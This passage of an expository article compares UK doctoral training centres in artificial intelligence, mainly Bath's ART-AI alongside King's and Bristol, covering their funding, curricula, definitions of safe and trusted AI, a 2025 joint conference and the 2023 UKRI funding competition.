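| Health | Imperial College London | AI for healthcare | Aldo Faisal | – | Won |
| Health | Leeds | Medical diagnosis and care | David Hogg | – | Shortlisted, lost |
| Health | University College London (UCL) | AI-enabled healthcare systems | Geraint Rees | – | Shortlisted, lost |
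| Environment | Cambridge | Environmental risks | Emily Shuckburgh | – | None on shortlist |
| Environment | Exeter | Environmental intelligence | Gavin Shaddick | Over 50 | Shortlisted, lost |
| Language | Edinburgh | Natural language processing | Mirella Lapata | – | Won |
| Language | Sheffield | Speech and language technologies | Thomas Hain | At least 60 | None on shortlist |
| Other | Bath | Accountable, responsible and transparent AI | Eamonn O'Neill | At least 60 | None on shortlist |
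| Other | Bristol | Interactive AI | Peter Flach | At least 50 | Won |
| Other | Glasgow | Socially intelligent artificial agents | Alessandro Vinciarelli | – | Shortlisted, lost |
| Other | King's College London | Safe and trusted AI | Michael Luck | About 65 | Shortlisted, lost |
| Other | Queen Mary University of London | AI and music | Simon Dixon | – | Shortlisted, lost |
| Other | Southampton | Nano-electronic devices and systems | Tim Norman | – | None on shortlist |
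| Other | Swansea | Machine learning and advanced computing | Gert Aarts | – | Shortlisted, lost |
| Other | UCL | Foundational AI | David Barber | – | None on shortlist |

Twelve of the sixteen centres focused on either a field of use, such as medicine or music, or a branch of the technology, such as language processing. Bath's subject was how people should build, use and govern AI in any field. King's, Bristol and Glasgow came closest to this, since all three were concerned with how AI behaves towards people. But if the funders wanted a centre on the consequences of AI as a whole, to fill a gap between the technical and medical ones, Bath was the only winner that offered one.

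Bath, like twelve of the other fifteen centres, had no other institution on its grant, so it had to find its computer scientists, engineers and social scientists on one campus. Of the other three, King's ran its centre with Imperial, Swansea had four partner universities, and Cambridge had the British Antarctic Survey.

EPSRC's parallel competition funded some centres on related subjects. Bristol leads one on trust, identity, privacy and security in large-scale infrastructures, with Bath as its partner, and Nottingham runs one called "Creating Our Lives in Data". Bath's subject was unusual among the sixteen AI centres, but less so among all 91 centres that the two competitions funded.

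### Size and money

ART-AI had a slightly larger grant and slightly fewer planned students than the average centre, so UKRI spent about 15 per cent more per planned student at Bath than the programme average. New courses for students from three backgrounds might explain some of the difference. The true difference may also be smaller, because Bath's target of 60 was a minimum and the programme's total of 1,000 is a round number.

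The sums that universities announced are a poor guide to their grants. The University of Sheffield advertised "over £8m" for its centre, but this includes money from the university itself and from companies such as Google and Amazon, so the larger figure can't be compared directly with what Bath received. At the University of Bristol, 23 partners agreed to contribute around £3 million in cash and in kind. That is less than the programme average of £4.9 million, though a centre with a smaller total could still have more cash to spend. When Queen Mary bid again in 2023, it listed £1.3 million in cash and £2.6 million in kind separately.

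### King's: assurance from explicit models

King's College London's centre addressed a question close to Bath's with one family of methods, "model-based" AI. It would train about 65 scientists and engineers in these methods, according to the college's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). In model-based AI, also called symbolic AI, people use an explicit formal language to describe what a system knows and how it may act. Software can then check the description and prove that certain errors cannot occur. Most recent AI instead learns patterns from data, and even its engineers may be unable to explain why it reached a particular answer.

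The centre's main research areas followed from that choice and included verification and testing, logic, automated planning, and methods of argument that let a system explain itself or reach a decision with a person. Another area, "norms and provenance", covered rules for behaviour within organisations and ways to track where data came from. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 funded places for the following September, about the same as Bath's average intake.

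King's also defined its terms, which Bath had not done in its announcement. King's College London's leaflet *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (December 2019) defines a system as safe when its makers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and as trusted when ordinary users can feel confident in it and its decisions.

The definition of safety is much the stronger of the two. Confidence is the user's state of mind, and it can be misplaced, as Bath's work with talking robots had suggested. King's had a partial answer to this problem, because an explanation drawn from a verified model at least describes what the system does.

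Suppose the bank in the earlier example wrote its lending policy as a formal model. A researcher could prove that the software never refuses anyone for debts below the limit, and could print the rule behind each refusal. Provenance records would help the researcher trace an outdated entry from the credit agency. But the proof would not show that the limit was fair, or that the bank should leave such decisions to software. King's taught its students about the ethical, social and legal implications of AI, including regulation, as an addition to a technical doctorate. At Bath, a student could write a thesis on those questions.

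King's named no companies in its announcement but promised contact with start-ups and large corporations. Its partners had a say in designing the training, according to the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*. Bath's partners included a financial regulator and a church, which suited a centre that also wanted to study the people who oversee AI.

### Bristol: people in the loop

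Bristol studied "human-in-the-loop" AI, in which people play an essential part, for instance by supplying knowledge, questioning an answer or making the final decision. Peter Flach, the director, argued that getting the interaction right was critical to making AI "safe, fair, and intelligible". At the bank, a Bristol student might design a system that lets a loan officer challenge a recommendation and the applicant correct her record before anyone decides.

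This approach treats trustworthiness as dependent on the user as well as the software. Its obvious weakness is that the user may add very little. A loan officer with forty cases to clear before lunch, for example, may approve whatever the software recommends. Researchers can test for that, but they need to study the workplace as well as the program.

Bristol planned for at least 50 students. They spent their first year on data-driven AI, knowledge-driven AI, human–AI interaction and responsible AI, and the next three on a research project, according to a University of Bristol advert. The partners included Facebook, Microsoft Research, EDF Energy, Ordnance Survey and the defence company QinetiQ.

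Andrew Charlesworth, a law professor, and Miranda Mowbray, a computer scientist, led Bristol's teaching on responsible AI (University of Bristol, *Professor Andrew Charlesworth to be part of new Centre for Doctoral Training*, 2019). It drew on law and the social sciences, was part of both the taught courses and the project work, and covered transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Bristol's curriculum therefore included all three of the principles in the title of Bath's centre.

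The two centres differed more in whom they admitted. Bristol's students all came from technical fields, so Bristol could assume more knowledge when teaching them and aimed to make them responsible designers. Bath accepted less shared knowledge among its students so that its engineers would study alongside people trained to ask different questions.

Centres with narrower subjects taught ethics too, so a student who wanted to learn to build AI responsibly had plenty of choice among the sixteen. Sheffield promised "particular attention" to ethical issues in AI research, especially in speech and language, and one of its suggested projects there was the automatic analysis of political abuse on social media. Edinburgh had its compulsory course of case studies.

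### Working together

UKRI's website has reports of the AI centres' meetings, and some centres also organised joint events. On 28 and 29 October 2025, ART-AI and the centres at King's and Exeter held a conference at a hotel in Bath. More than 120 students, academics and people from industry came, and students presented over 40 posters, according to ART-AI CDT's *The 2025 UKRI Inter AI CDT Conference* (2025).

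The sessions did not always match the centres' titles. King's students, from the more technical centre, ran a session on how to influence policy, with speakers from Parliament and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. A Bath lecturer, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, hosted one on whether large language models can reason. ART-AI students organised a discussion of AI's effects on jobs, whose topics included retraining and universal basic income. Exeter's students presented work on balancing the electricity grid and forecasting the impact of tropical cyclones.

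Caitlin Bentley of King's led a workshop on a problem that Bath had created by admitting such different students. Technical researchers may value a new method that has no use yet, while social scientists may care more about what AI does to society, so they can disagree about whether a piece of work is rigorous or new. Bentley used a recent study to look for ways to reconcile these views. Two ART-AI students, Ben Rogers and Joshua Tenn, took a more practical approach by having teams of people from different disciplines invent an AI product and make a poster about it.

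### The 2023 competition

UKRI made fewer but larger awards in its next AI competition. Panels met on 25 and 26 April 2023 and invited 32 teams to submit full proposals by 13 July. Just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, UKRI announced 12 winners, who shared £117 million. The average award was £9.75 million, more than 50% larger than in the first competition. Partners added £110 million in cash and in kind.

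Four of the existing centres won funding for successors. Flach at Bristol and Faisal at Imperial each led a winning bid in the same field as before. Edinburgh won the other two. Simpson's new centre builds on his existing one in biomedical AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *UKRI announces funding for three new CDTs in artificial intelligence* (2023), and Lapata joined the team for a new centre in language processing under a different director. Southampton also won a centre, but in AI and sustainability, and the director of its nano-electronics centre was not on the team. Cambridge is a partner in Manchester's winning bid on decision-making in complex systems, which has little to do with environmental risk, the field of Cambridge's existing centre.

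Seven others reached the shortlist and lost. Leeds, Queen Mary, Swansea and King's bid under the directors of their existing centres, and UCL put forward its healthcare centre under a new director. Exeter and Glasgow changed both the leader and the emphasis. Leeds lost despite telling the panel that its centre had "operated a highly effective model since 2019". Already running a centre seems to have helped little by this stage, since four of the eleven follow-on bids won, compared with eight of the other twenty-one.

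UKRI (2023) published the full team behind each of the 32 shortlisted proposals, and none included anyone from Bath. UKRI did not publish the outlines it rejected, so it is unclear whether Bath applied unsuccessfully or decided not to compete. Sheffield's centre and UCL's Foundational AI centre are in the same position.

Even a rejection would be weak evidence about the quality of ART-AI, because the panels were choosing among plans for new centres. When they met in April 2023, Bath's first students were still in their fourth year, so there were no finished doctorates to judge.

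Bath would have faced far more competition for its subject than in 2018. "Responsible and Trustworthy AI" was now one of the funders' priority areas, and at least seven of the shortlisted bids had responsibility, trust or the interests of the public as their main theme. Four of them won:

- York, on the safety of autonomous systems throughout their working lives
- Edinburgh, on responsible language processing
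- Heriot-Watt, with Edinburgh, on dependable robots
- Northumbria, on AI designed around the needs of citizens

King's, Glasgow and Nottingham submitted more general proposals on responsible AI and lost. The panels may have preferred proposals that tied responsibility to a particular technology, which would have counted against a bid like Bath's. But Northumbria won with a plan nearly as broad as ART-AI's, with examples from democracy, welfare and migration. Seven results, without the panels' reasons, are too few to establish a preference.

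Two of the losing bids had much in common with Bath's centre. Glasgow proposed to give 53 students an integrated master's year, with courses from all the disciplines involved, followed by three years of research. It argued that there were "very limited opportunities" to learn these skills, although ART-AI had been teaching them for more than three years.

King's had moved further from its original plan. Its new bid combined symbolic AI with systems that learn from data, added teaching in social science, law and philosophy, and offered support to students without a computing background. It also replaced the weak definition of trust with "well-placed confidence" that a system's decisions were appropriate and upheld society's values.

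The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* claimed that York had the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme "focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence". The claim depends on the word "solely", because King's had been training students in safe and trusted AI since 2019.

Some universities kept offering doctoral programmes after their funding bids failed. King's College London reused the name of its failed bid, STaR-AI, for its own doctoral programme, run by staff in informatics, digital humanities and law. Exeter took applications for 2024 and told later applicants to look out for details of 2025 entry, according to the University of Exeter's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Environmental Intelligence*. Bath has admitted 13 students since its last UKRI-funded cohort. Bristol, whose bid succeeded,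 has closed its old centre to new applicants and sends them to the new one.
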